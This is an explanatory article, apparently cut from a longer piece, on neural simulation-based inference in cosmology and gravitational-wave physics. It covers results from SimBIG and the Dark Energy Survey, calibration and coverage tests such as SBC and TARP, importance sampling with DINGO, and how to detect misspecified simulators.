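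For the real galaxies, the network estimated a matter density of 0.267, with an uncertainty of about 0.03, and a clustering amplitude of 0.762, with an uncertainty of about 0.036. These constraints were 1.76 and 1.92 times tighter than those from SimBIG's power spectrum analysis. The comparison is a fair test of the network's contribution because both analyses use the same galaxies and the same kind of simulator. The network's constraints were tighter even though its cells blur out some of the small scales that the power spectrum included.

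The size of the gain depends on the other assumptions in the analysis. In *SIMBIG*, Hahn, Lemos and colleagues (2023) added outside information about the density of ordinary matter, based on the elements that formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. Conventional analyses commonly use this prior. With it, the network's advantage over SimBIG's power spectrum analysis fell to a factor of 1.42 for the matter density and 1.75 for the clustering amplitude. Compared with a conventional analysis of roughly the same galaxies, the network's constraint was 2.33 times tighter on the clustering amplitude but slightly worse on the matter density.

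A more surprising comparison in the same paper is between the network and the *bispectrum*, which extends the power spectrum from pairs of points to triangles and has an explicit definition. The bispectrum gave tighter constraints than the network on every parameter except the clustering amplitude, although the network had access to the whole distribution. This was partly because Lemos and colleagues had deliberately limited the network.

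### Three years of lensing maps

The Dark Energy Survey has produced the largest group of such results. From its first three years of images, researchers measured the shapes of 100 million galaxies across about a tenth of the sky and used them to reconstruct maps of the matter in front of those galaxies.

Jeffrey and colleagues simulated these maps using Gower Street, a collection of 791 simulations of the whole sky. The simulations vary the same parameters as SimBIG, as well as the mass of neutrinos and *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a property of empty space that never changes, *w* is exactly −1. Each simulated sky fits four copies of the survey's area, which makes more than 3,000 synthetic surveys. To add realistic noise, the team rotated each real galaxy by a random angle, which erases the lensing signal but keeps the variety of shapes.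 They also simulated errors in the galaxies' distances and shapes, and the tendency of neighbouring galaxies to line up even without lensing.

Their networks learn the likelihood, q(s|θ), rather than the posterior. The loss is the same with s and θ exchanged, and the researchers multiply the result by the prior afterwards. This suits simulations that take a lot of computing time, because the team could run extra ones wherever the networks were least certain, whereas neural posterior estimation requires the simulated parameter values to follow the prior. The researchers can also change the prior later without retraining.

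Jeffrey and colleagues combined the power spectrum with an image network. Williamson, Makinen and colleagues (2025), in a later paper in the series *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, used the same simulations but compressed the maps better. They first reduced the power spectra to ten numbers. They then split the map into three patches and trained a network on each in turn to extract four numbers that added as much information as possible to the earlier ones. After repeating this with four sets of networks, they reduced the resulting 88 numbers to seven.

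*SBi3PCF* (Gebauer, Halder and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same galaxies more cautiously. It added one new statistic to the usual pair correlations. This statistic measures whether the correlations are stronger in patches of sky that contain more matter. A fixed formula, rather than a neural network, compresses the data to 17 numbers, and a normalizing flow then learns the likelihood from 60,000 synthetic surveys. Theorists can calculate how the new statistic should depend on the clustering amplitude, which nobody can do for the output of an image network.

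The table compares the results with conventional ones. S_8 is the combination of clustering amplitude and matter density that lensing measures best. *w* is free to vary in every row.

| Analysis | Data | Matter density | S_8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, original priors | Pair correlations | 0.314 (+0.066, −0.056) | 0.731 (+0.039, −0.029) |
| Conventional, priors matched by Williamson and colleagues | Pair correlations | 0.303 (+0.040, −0.051) | 0.813 (+0.020, −0.029) |
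| Jeffrey and colleagues | Power spectrum and image network | 0.283 (+0.020, −0.027) | 0.804 (+0.025, −0.017) |
| Williamson and colleagues | Power spectrum and complementary networks | 0.325 ± 0.024 | 0.808 ± 0.017 |
| Gebauer and colleagues | Pair correlations and their variation between patches | 0.272 (+0.038, −0.033) | 0.784 (+0.024, −0.021) |
| Microwave background and galaxy distances | Independent of lensing | 0.304 (+0.011, −0.012) | 0.826 (+0.010, −0.011) |

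The two conventional rows for lensing show how much priors can affect the result. Jeffrey, Williamson and their colleagues did not allow *w* to fall below −1, while the original conventional analysis did. When Williamson and colleagues repeated the conventional analysis with their own priors, it gave an S_8 of 0.813 instead of 0.731. Someone who compared the networks' results with the original value might have credited the networks with a change they did not cause. When Gebauer and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own result, S_8 rose to 0.803.

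With matched priors, the networks and the conventional method agree, and the networks are more precise. Williamson and colleagues measure precision with a *figure of merit*, which increases as the region of plausible parameter values shrinks. The networks' figure of merit for the matter density, S_8 and *w* together is 2.85 times that of the conventional analysis. Because it describes a volume in three dimensions, the gain for each parameter is only a factor of about 1.4. For Gebauer and colleagues' new statistic, the corresponding increase is a factor of 1.59, or about 1.17 for each parameter.

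The two analyses agree less well on the matter density than on S_8. The estimate rose from 0.283 in Jeffrey and colleagues' analysis to 0.325 in Williamson and colleagues', a change of well over one and a half times the stated uncertainty. Both teams used the same data and simulator, so neither can explain the change. Both posteriors could still be correct, because each network keeps different information and noise from the maps. But neither error bar shows how far the estimate might move if another team compressed the same maps differently.

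The next analysis in the series will use more data and far more simulations. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (Thomsen, Bucko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes both lensing maps and maps of galaxy positions as input and was trained on more than a million synthetic surveys. In tests on simulated data, its figure of merit for the matter density and S_8 was two to three times that of pair statistics.

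### Why cosmologists accept the added risk

The main attraction is precision that would otherwise take years of observing. With *w* free to vary, Williamson and colleagues' analysis of three years of lensing maps gave smaller uncertainties than the survey's conventional analysis of six years of data, even though the conventional analysis also used galaxy positions. The priors differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough.

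Conventional methods also rely on assumptions that are not quite right. They usually assume a Gaussian likelihood, but according to Jeffrey and colleagues, this can fail even for pair statistics once realistic survey effects are included. It is also often easier to simulate a defect than to correct for it. For example, BOSS missed some galaxies because its fibres could not touch. Their absence distorts the power spectrum on small scales, and according to Hahn and colleagues, the standard correction does not fully fix this. A simulator can reproduce the defect with one extra step that removes galaxies from the synthetic catalogues if BOSS would have missed them for the same reason.

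Trained networks can also produce a posterior for a new dataset quickly, without further simulations, so researchers can test them on thousands of synthetic surveys to check whether the error bars are right. This check often takes too much computing with conventional methods.

One objection is that nobody knows what an image network responds to. Williamson and colleagues reply that their method is not a black box in the sense that matters. The network only defines a statistic, much as a formula defines the power spectrum, and simulations provide the relation between that statistic and the parameters. Jeffrey and colleagues add that a badly chosen statistic cannot bias the answer, because the real and simulated maps go through the same compression. Losing information only makes the posterior wider, and a useless statistic would return the prior.

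This reply answers the concern that the network might perform poorly, but it fails if the simulator is wrong, because a statistic can then behave differently on the real sky than on simulated ones. The power spectrum has the same weakness, but cosmologists know which scales it uses and have studied how gas affects it at those scales.

A more informative statistic also makes errors in the simulator more damaging. In the earlier example, θ has a prior of variance 1 and x has noise of variance 1. Adding a second measurement, y, with noise of variance 0.1 in the simulator, shrinks the posterior's uncertainty from 0.71 to 0.29, because y gets five-sixths of the weight in the estimate. If the real y is too high by 0.6 because of an effect missing from the simulator, the estimate moves by 0.5, or 1.7 times the stated uncertainty. If y had noise of variance 1 instead, the same error would move the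 estimate by 0.2, about a third of the stated uncertainty. A simulator that is accurate enough for the power spectrum may therefore not be accurate enough for a network.

The teams have responded by giving up some precision. Gebauer and colleagues ignored separations smaller than about half the Moon's width, where gas blown out of galaxies has the most effect, and Thomsen and colleagues blurred their maps because they did not trust their physics on finer scales. Lemos and colleagues made it harder for their network to pick up fine details of the simulations by switching off some of its units at random during training and penalising large weights. They tightened these restrictions until the network also gave correct answers on catalogues from other simulators.

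They report that they could have obtained significantly tighter constraints from networks that passed only the tests on their own simulator. But publishing those constraints would have required assuming that the simulator was right about every aspect of the observations, and they did not believe any simulator of galaxies was.

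## Testing whether the stated uncertainties are right

Cosmologists can test whether the network returns the right posterior for simulated data before they take on the harder question of whether the simulator matches the sky. Training brings the network's posterior closer to the true one, but with limited simulations it may still be far off. Researchers cannot compare the two directly, because the true posterior is unknown for almost any realistic simulator. But they know which parameter values went into each simulation, and they can run new simulations that were not used in training.

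### Coverage

*Coverage* is how often stated intervals contain the true value. If a network produces a 68% interval for the matter density in each of 1,000 new simulations, about 680 of the intervals should contain the value used in the simulation. Chance makes this number vary by about 15 either way.

Suppose that only 500 of 1,000 68% intervals contain the true value, instead of about 680. The shortfall is 12 times the chance variation, so the network has a real fault. If its posteriors are bell curves with the right centres, a 68% interval should extend one standard deviation either side of the centre, but an interval that contains the true value half the time extends only 0.67 standard deviations. The stated uncertainties are therefore about a third too small, and a result of 0.30 ± 0.02 should have been 0.30 ± 0.03.

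The intervals would also contain the truth about half the time if the uncertainties were the right size but every estimate was too high by 0.9 times the stated uncertainty.

Testing a network on one simulation is nearly useless. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) points this out with an example much like the case solved by hand above. In the paper's example, the prior and the measurement noise both have variance 1. Suppose the true θ is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1, which is unlikely but possible. The correct posterior is 1.05 ± 0.71, and its 68% interval misses the truth. A faulty program that used variances ten times too large would report 1.05 ± 2.24, and its interval would contain the truth. Anyone who judged by this simulation alone would reject the correct program and keep the faulty one.

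### Simulation-based calibration

Talts and colleagues propose a test that uses many simulations and also gives a clue to what is wrong:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior. This is the true value for the round.
2. Run the simulator with that value.
3. Give the synthetic data to the network and draw 999 samples from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the samples are smaller than the true value. This count, the *rank*, lies between 0 and 999.
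5. Repeat for many rounds and plot a histogram of the ranks.

The histogram is flat if the network's posterior is correct. Each round draws a true value from the prior and generates data from it, so among rounds that give the same data, the true values follow the true posterior. If the network's 999 samples also come from that posterior, the true value is one of 1,000 draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank among them.

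If the stated uncertainties are right, 1,000 rounds sorted into ten bars should put about 100 ranks in each. Counts will vary by chance, but 99% of the bars should hold between 76 and 124. The table shows the counts to expect from networks with various faults, assuming the posteriors are bell curves.

| Fault in the posterior | Lowest bar | Two middle bars, each | Highest bar | 68% intervals that contain the truth |
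|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68% |
| Uncertainties about a third too small | 192 | 68 | 192 | 50% |
| Uncertainties 50% too large | 27 | 148 | 27 | 86% |
| Estimates too high by 0.9 of the uncertainty | 351 | 75 and 60 | 15 | 51% |

Uncertainties that are too small produce a U-shaped histogram, because the true value often falls above or below nearly all the samples. Uncertainties that are too large produce a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias. When the samples are too high, the true value ranks low and the histogram is tallest on the left. The second and fourth rows have almost the same coverage, but their histograms are easy to tell apart.

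Many conventional methods draw each posterior sample close to the previous one. Talts and colleagues show that such correlated samples cause false alarms by putting spikes at both ends of the histogram even when the posterior is correct. A normalizing flow does not have this problem because its samples are independent.

A more serious weakness is that the test checks one number at a time. Deistler and colleagues note that a network can pass for every parameter separately and still get the relation between parameters wrong. In lensing, a network that missed the relation between the matter density and the clustering amplitude would report far too large an uncertainty on S_8. Researchers can also rank S_8, or any other number they can compute from the parameters, but they have to think to do so.

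### Overconfident algorithms

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured the coverage of seven algorithms, including neural posterior estimation and two versions of approximate Bayesian computation. They used seven test problems, including a queue, an epidemic, predators and prey, streams of stars pulled apart by the Milky Way, and merging black holes. They trained with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations and checked intervals at levels from 5% to 95%.

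Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions contained the truth less often than they should have. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but it could still occur with many. It also affected approximate Bayesian computation, so the problem was not limited to neural networks.

Methods that concentrate on a single observation did worst. Several of these work in rounds, using a first rough posterior to choose where to simulate next. Hermans and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the method runs no simulations at values the first posterior wrongly excluded, and so never corrects the error. These methods are also hard to test, because each new simulated observation needs its own simulations and training. Hermans and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 300 times for each setting. On the problems that all the methods could handle,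 this took an average of about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 days for methods that train one network for all observations. They recommend the single-network methods for sensitive work.

This result applies to the algorithms of 2021 at particular settings, and it does not show that any given measurement in cosmology is overconfident. But the number of simulations cosmologists use is often in the range where overconfidence was worst. SimBIG had 2,000 simulations of gravity, although it made ten galaxy catalogues from each.

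A team can correct the width of its intervals by relabeling them, without retraining the network. In the example where 68% intervals contain the truth half the time, the network's 86% intervals contain it 68% of the time, so the team can publish those as its 68% intervals. This corrects the average width but does not move a posterior that is in the wrong place.

One way to reduce overconfidence is to train several networks on the same simulations and average their posteriors. Where the networks disagree, the averaged posterior is wider. Hermans and colleagues found that groups of five consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, although some groups were still overconfident.

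Later methods change the training itself. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a doctoral thesis, the main one is *balancing*. It started with a relative of neural posterior estimation in which a network sees pairs of parameters and data. Half of the pairs are matched, so that the parameters produced the data, and the other half are shuffled. The network gives each pair a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the pair is matched. The ideal score is

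d = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)]

where p(θ, x) is the probability of the pair among the matched ones and p(θ) p(x) its probability among the shuffled ones. Take the ideal network's average score on matched pairs and add its average score on shuffled pairs. The denominator cancels, which leaves the total probability of the matched pairs, so the sum is exactly 1. Balancing penalises a network during training if its own sum is anything else. A network that averages 0.9 on matched pairs and 0.3 on shuffled ones has a sum of 1.2, and has to lower its scores somewhere.

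If a network meets this condition, the ratio of the ideal score to the network's score averages at least 1 over the matched pairs. So when the network errs, it tends to give the true parameters too little probability rather than too much. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced networks were mostly either close to calibrated or underconfident. But a network that scores every pair 0.5 also meets the condition, and its posterior is just the prior.

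For simulators so slow that a team can run them only a few times, Delaunoy instead uses Bayesian neural networks. Many different networks fit a handful of simulations equally well, so this method averages over a distribution of possible networks. Bayesian neural networks were also less overconfident than ordinary networks.

Both works assume that an interval that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. If it is too narrow, scientists may reject a correct theory and spend years on wrong ones, whereas if it is too wide, it only fails to rule something out. That seems right for testing a theory, but in cosmology the main reason to use a network is precision, which wider intervals reduce. The networks in Williamson and colleagues' lensing analysis improved the precision on each parameter by a factor of about 1.4, and uncertainties 40% too large would have cancelled that gain.

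### Many parameters at once

For several parameters together, the usual 68% region is the smallest one that holds 68% of the posterior. To check whether it contains the true values, researchers need the posterior density at those values, but some networks can produce only samples.

Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, introduced a test that needs only samples from the posterior, called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points). (Lemos also led SimBIG's image-network analysis.) For each simulation, the researcher picks a random reference point in parameter space, measures its distance to the true values, and calculates the fraction of posterior samples that lie closer to the point than the true values do. If 300 out of 1,000 do, the fraction is 0.3. As with ranks, if the posterior is correct, the true values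 behave like any other sample from it, so over many simulations the fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Lemos and colleagues built a set of biased posteriors designed to pass the usual test. The bias grew with the true value's distance from the centre of the parameter range, and the errors cancelled in the coverage of the smallest regions. The usual test therefore missed the bias, but TARP detected it. TARP also works with very many parameters. In a simplified lensing problem, the unknowns were the 256 pixels of a distant galaxy's undistorted image. With 500 simulations, TARP passed a method known to be exact and detected a subtle bias in the samples from another.

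A posterior with the right coverage around every possible reference point, including points chosen by looking at the data, is provably the true posterior. A real test uses a limited number of points and simulations, so it can only approach this standard.

The results are usually plotted as a curve of actual coverage against stated coverage, which follows the diagonal if the posterior is correct. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026), an analysis of the exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distances, interprets a TARP curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and one above it as excessive caution, but that rule applies to the older test, not to TARP. When a posterior is too narrow, its samples bunch together, so the truth is usually either nearer to a random point than almost all of them or further from it than almost all of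 them. The fraction of samples nearer to the point than the truth is therefore usually close to 0 or 1, and the TARP curve runs above the diagonal at first and below it later. This doesn't affect the supernova result, because its curve lies almost on the diagonal, but someone with a worse curve could misdiagnose the fault.

### An estimator that ignores the data

Suppose the visitor at the bus stop never looks at her watch and gives the summer timetable a probability of 50% however long she waits. Over many visits to towns where each timetable is in force half the time, she will be perfectly calibrated, even though she has learned nothing about which timetable applies on any visit.

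Astronomers have met this problem in mapping matter in three dimensions, which requires the distances of billions of galaxies. For most galaxies, they estimate distance by using colours to infer the redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands, which increases with distance. Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches*, compared programs that do this, ahead of a ten-year survey by the Rubin Observatory in Chile. They gave the programs 44,404 simulated galaxies with known redshifts to learn from. The programs then returned a probability distribution for the redshift of each of 399,356 other simulated galaxies.

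Eleven of the twelve entries in the comparison were real methods. The twelfth, *trainZ*, ignored the galaxies' colours and gave every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set. It beat the real methods on nearly all the measures, according to *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026), which uses trainZ as a control.

This happened because most of the measures assessed the galaxies as a group. The training galaxies were a fair sample, so a 68% interval from their redshift distribution contains the true redshifts of about 68% of the test galaxies, and the distribution of ranks is flat. Schmidt and colleagues had little choice but to use group measures, because each simulated galaxy came with one true redshift and no true distribution to compare with.

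They recommend a different measure, the *conditional density estimate loss*, which gives credit for the probability placed on each galaxy's own redshift:

loss = average over galaxies of [∫ q(z)² dz − 2 q(z_true)]

Here q is the distribution that a program returns for a galaxy, and a lower loss is better. Suppose that half of all galaxies are near and half are far, and replace the integral by a sum over the two cases. TrainZ assigns 50% to near and 50% to far for every galaxy, so its loss is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. A program that uses the colours assigns 90% to one answer and is right 90% of the time. Its squared probabilities add up to 0.82, and the probability it places on the truth also averages 0.82, so its loss is 0.82 − 2 × 0.82 = −0.82. Both programs are perfectly calibrated, but the one that uses the colours has a much lower loss.

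TrainZ is still useful to someone who wants only the overall spread of distances in a representative sample, because it gets that exactly right. This is one reason Schmidt and colleagues want measures suited to each scientific use. TrainZ loses this advantage when the sample is unrepresentative, and the 2026 study, which deliberately uses imperfect training sets, predicts that it will do badly.

A cosmologist's network that always returns the prior, much as trainZ always returns the distribution of its training set, has perfect coverage because the true values in the test simulations were drawn from that prior. It also passes TARP if the reference points are independent of the data. Lemos and colleagues tested such an estimator on a problem where the correct posterior was about 70 times narrower than the prior. It passed with independent reference points and failed when they placed each point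 near that simulation's first measurement. Hermans and colleagues suggest also reporting the average of log q(θ|x) − log p(θ) at the true values, where q is the estimated posterior and p is the prior. This average is zero for an estimator that always returns the prior.

A posterior identical to the prior would be so obviously wrong that no cosmologist would publish it, but partial versions of this fault are harder to spot. Coverage is averaged over all the simulations, so posteriors that are too narrow for some data can partly cancel out those that are too wide for other data. A cosmologist has only one real map and wants to know whether the uncertainties for that map are right. Deistler and colleagues describe local tests, which check calibration for a specific observation. These tests need many more simulations, and some need another trained network, which can make its own errors.

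### When researchers can compute the likelihood

Physicists who study gravitational waves have a much better check. These waves are ripples in space made by events such as the merger of two black holes, and the LIGO detectors in the United States record them along with a lot of noise. A physicist can calculate the expected wave from parameters such as the two masses, subtract it from the recording and work out how probable the remainder is as noise. This probability is the likelihood, and she needs a network only because conventional methods repeat the calculation an enormous number of times.

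Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, check a network called DINGO in this way. DINGO uses neural posterior estimation to produce samples θ_i from its posterior q. Each sample then gets a weight:

w_i = likelihood × prior / q = p(d|θ_i) p(θ_i) / q(θ_i|d)

The numerator is the true posterior times a constant, so if the network is exactly right, all the weights are equal. If the network puts too many samples in some region, those samples get low weights, and the weighted samples still follow the true posterior. This technique, *importance sampling*, both tests and corrects the posterior for the actual observation rather than for an average over simulations.

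The *efficiency* measures how unequal the weights are:

efficiency = (Σ w_i)² / (n Σ w_i²)

The efficiency is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the number of samples times the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 when all the weights are equal. For four samples with weights 4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 4.3² / (4 × 16.03), or about 0.29. These four samples are equivalent to only about 1.15 independent samples, because one of them has nearly all the weight.

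An estimator that ignored the data would have low efficiency. In Lemos and colleagues' problem, where the prior passed the coverage tests, its efficiency would be about 2% for a true value near the middle of the prior, even with a single parameter.

Dax and colleagues analysed 42 black hole mergers with each of two waveform models, which approximate the wave that general relativity predicts in different ways. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one model and 4.4% with the other. These figures are better than they look because the analysis has 15 parameters. If the parameters were independent, a network with 86% efficiency on each would reach only about 10% overall. With 100,000 samples per merger, an efficiency of 10.9% is equivalent to 10,900 perfect samples. Analysis with the slower waveform model took about ten hours per merger, whereas conventional sampling would have taken months.

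The correction also worked in a comparison with a conventional analysis. For one early merger, the network's posterior for the masses was visibly off, but after weighting it matched the conventional one almost perfectly.

Low efficiency often pointed to a real problem with the data. Dax and colleagues gave DINGO a recording that contained no merger, only a *glitch* (a short burst of detector noise). DINGO still returned a posterior, but the efficiency was about 0.001%, so one of the 100,000 samples carried practically all the weight. They also altered random noise until the network returned nearly the same posterior as for the first merger ever detected. Someone who saw only the posterior would have mistaken the noise for a merger, but the efficiency was only 0.006%.

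Efficiency can be low even when the data are good. Kolmus, Janquart and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning neural posterior estimation for gravitational wave inference*, found that a network's efficiency varies across the parameter range and is low where it has trained on few similar signals. They showed this with a chain of weights on springs, where light weights oscillate fast and a small change in mass alters the signal a lot. A prior that gave every mass the same probability left the network with too few similar examples at the light end. By briefly retraining a network on one observation, they raised the efficiency from nearly zero to between 10% and 80% in ten minutes. A low efficiency therefore needs investigating before anyone attributes it to the detector.

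High efficiency can also mislead, because importance sampling can correct only the samples it has. Suppose the network in the example above had never produced the sample with weight 4. The other three weights are equal, so the efficiency would have been a perfect 1, even with nearly all of the posterior missing. The training loss makes this unlikely, since it heavily penalises a network for giving almost no probability to a true value, but Dax and colleagues acknowledge that it still happens occasionally with real data. They advise drawing more samples and checking whether the average weight stabilises. In the example, the average would jump from 0.1 to about 1.1 when the missing sample appeared.

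In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (November 2026), Su, Yang and Wang used the method to look for departures from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They added six parameters to the usual 15. Each changes one term in the formula for the wave's rhythm as the black holes spiral together, and all six are zero if the theory is right. The researchers analysed the first merger ever detected, in 2015, and a similar one from 2025 with a signal about three times as strong.

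The efficiency was 1.21% for the first merger and 0.041% for the second. The second figure is lower than for some of the events that Dax and colleagues marked as suspect, but Su and colleagues drew 2.5 million samples, which gave an effective sample size of 1,037. They also ran a conventional analysis of each merger, and the results agreed closely. This agreement is better evidence than the efficiency that the network's uncertainties are right, because the conventional sampler would not be expected to miss the same regions as the network. Not counting training, the network took 38 minutes for the first merger and 4.4 hours for the second, while the conventional analyses took 177 and 238 hours.

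The stronger signal was consistent with general relativity. For the 2015 signal, the 90% interval for the best-measured combination of the six parameters included zero, the value general relativity predicts, but only near its edge. To see how often noise alone would produce an offset this large, Su and colleagues simulated 1,000 similar mergers that obeyed general relativity exactly, each with different noise. The result was at least as far off in 115 of them (11.5%), so the offset is no evidence against the theory. This test would hardly have been feasible with a conventional sampler, which would have needed 177 hours per analysis, or 20 years for all 1,000 run one after another.

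Cosmologists cannot use the method for SimBIG's galaxies or for networks trained on lensing maps, because they have no likelihood from which to compute the weights. They have to rely on coverage tests and similar checks instead.

### The assumption behind all these tests

Hermans and colleagues state that they assume the simulator is an accurate model of reality, and Talts and colleagues test only the computation. In an earlier example, a second measurement, y, was 0.6 too high in reality because of an effect missing from the simulator. A network trained on that simulator could still pass every coverage test, because the test simulations would also lack the effect. Its 68% intervals would contain the truth in 68% of new simulations, but only about 23% of the time on real data.

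Importance sampling would not help in this example, because the likelihood used to compute the weights would leave out the same effect. The network could have an efficiency of 100% and still give the wrong answer. DINGO's efficiency collapsed on the glitch because no merger in its model produces such a recording. Here, though, an error of 0.6 in y looks just like a slightly larger θ, which the model allows.

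The test of general relativity has the same weakness. Su and colleagues calculated their 11.5% using one waveform model, black holes on nearly circular orbits, and Gaussian noise of fixed average strength. Real detectors also have glitches, and a glitch during a merger can look like a departure from general relativity.

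## Finding out whether the simulator is wrong

To check whether the simulator is right, researchers need to compare it with either the real data or a simulator that another group wrote.

### What counts as a wrong simulator

Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, give a formal definition of misspecification. For each setting θ of its parameters, a simulator produces data with some distribution P_θ. The real data come from an unknown process G. The simulator is misspecified if

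for every θ, P_θ ≠ G

Pierre and colleagues point out that practically every simulator is misspecified by this standard. The definition is also hard to apply because researchers have only samples from P_θ and G, and the real sky is a single sample.

A single sample can show that a simulator is wrong only if the simulator would almost never produce it. If the visitor at the bus stop waits 40 minutes, she knows that something is wrong with both of her timetables. She couldn't detect a problem from the 14-minute wait after a summer breakdown, because the winter timetable allows a wait that long. With a hundred waits, she could count the short and long ones and might find a mixture that neither timetable produces.

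*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a simulator must also produce the data by the right mechanism. A simulator with the wrong mechanism can still match the data, and then no comparison with the data will reveal the error. The paper concludes that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correct.

### An error that leaves no trace in the data

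Suppose that an instrument measures θ 100 times. In the simulator, each measurement is θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true value is 0.5, but the real instrument adds 0.3 to every reading and nobody knows it. If the measurements average 0.8, the posterior has

mean = 0.8 × 100/101 = 0.79
uncertainty = 1/√101 = 0.10

This answer is wrong by 2.9 times its stated uncertainty. A well-trained network would give the same answer and still pass every calibration test. The average of 0.8 also looks ordinary, since about 43% of simulated averages lie further from zero when θ is drawn from the prior. Taking more data makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 measurements the uncertainty would shrink to 0.01 and the answer would be wrong by 30 times that.

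This simulator is misspecified only under the stricter definition. It is not misspecified under Pierre and colleagues' formula, because it produces exactly the same data as the instrument when θ is set to 0.8.

Suppose the instrument is also noisier than the simulator assumes, so the variance of the 100 measurements is 1.6. The simulator predicts a variance of 1.00 ± 0.14 whatever the value of θ, and gives 1.6 or more only about once in 7,000 runs. A researcher who checks this second statistic will know the simulator is wrong. The table shows what she would find with each fault alone and with both.

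| Fault in the real instrument | Posterior (truth: 0.5) | Error, in stated uncertainties | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 ± 0.10 | Almost none | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Offset of 0.3 | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 2.9 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Extra noise | 0.50 ± 0.10 | Almost none | Ordinary | Alarm |
| Both | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 2.9 | Ordinary | Alarm |

The alarm does not depend on whether the estimate is wrong. Extra noise triggers it even though the estimate stays almost right, with a reported uncertainty of 0.10 that should be 0.13. The offset makes the estimate badly wrong without triggering the alarm.

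When both faults are present, the estimate is wrong and the alarm goes off, but for an unrelated reason. If the researcher corrects the noise in her simulator and repeats the analysis, she will get 0.79 ± 0.13. This is still wrong by 2.3 times the stated uncertainty, but the alarm no longer goes off. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call this the problem of attribution. A failed check rarely shows whether the fault lies in the physics, the model of the instrument or the network.

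### Comparing the real data with simulated data

The simplest diagnostic is a *prior predictive check*, in which researchers draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator, and see whether the real data fall within the range of the results. They can do this before training a network. The check misses any error that a different parameter value could imitate, such as the offset, and it is weaker when the prior is wide. If the prior in the example had a standard deviation of 10, even an offset of 5 would look ordinary.

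A *posterior predictive check* uses parameters from the posterior instead, to test whether the fitted model produces data like the real data. The posterior covers a much narrower range, but it has already been fitted to the data. In the example, the new simulated averages would be 0.79 ± 0.14, so the real average of 0.8 would look even more ordinary. The check is more useful for features that did not affect the fit, such as the variance, where it would flag a value of 1.6.

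Both checks depend on what the researcher compares. Pierre and colleagues give the example of two numbers that are related in the simulations. If the two always rise and fall together, real data with a high first number and a low second one are far outside anything simulated, even though each number is within its usual range. A researcher who plots the numbers one at a time will miss the problem. Richer summary statistics therefore give a better chance of detecting a wrong simulator, but they also make its errors more damaging.

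One way to avoid choosing a feature is to train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If it does better than chance, the simulator is detectably wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that the classifier may be relying on a tiny difference that doesn't affect the measurement. The classifier also needs many real examples, which particle physicists have and cosmologists usually don't.

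*Density-based* methods need only one real example. Researchers train a normalizing flow on the simulated summaries, without the parameters, to learn how often the simulator produces each combination of numbers. If the flow gives the real data a lower density than nearly all the simulations, the data are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. This would catch the mismatched pair of numbers but miss the offset, because the simulator often produces averages near 0.8.

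Neural networks can be especially unreliable on data unlike those they were trained on. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), conventional inference with a wrong model and plenty of data finds the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That value may be wrong, but it has a clear meaning. A neural network's training loss depends only on data that the simulator produces, so training does not control the network's output on other data, and two networks that perform equally well on simulated data may give different answers there. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) also says that likelihood-based methods may be more robust in this situation, as long as the real data are improbable under the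 model rather than impossible.

### Testing a network on another group's simulations

Researchers can also test the network on data from another group's simulator, which stands in for the real universe. They know the true parameters, as in a coverage test, but the data differ from the simulations used to train the network.

SimBIG, the project that analysed the BOSS galaxies, included such tests. One of its analyses described the galaxies with 3,677 *wavelet* coefficients, which measure patterns at different scales and how those patterns combine. Pierre and colleagues recount that this analysis gave biased clustering amplitudes on catalogues from two other simulation pipelines, and that leaving out small scales removed most of the bias. One of the two pipelines used the same gravity simulations as SimBIG but found the halos and placed the galaxies differently. Pierre and colleagues caution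 that the lack of reported bias in other SimBIG analyses may be due to weaker tests rather than better simulations.

SimBIG's simulations contain no gas. To study gas, many researchers use CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with Machine Learning Simulations), a collection of thousands of small simulations. Each simulation in the original collection follows a cube about 120 million light-years across. It cannot resolve individual stars or the surroundings of a black hole, so the programmers add *subgrid* recipes, which are approximate rules for processes too small to simulate. The most important recipes describe *feedback*, the heating and expulsion of gas by exploding stars and black holes.

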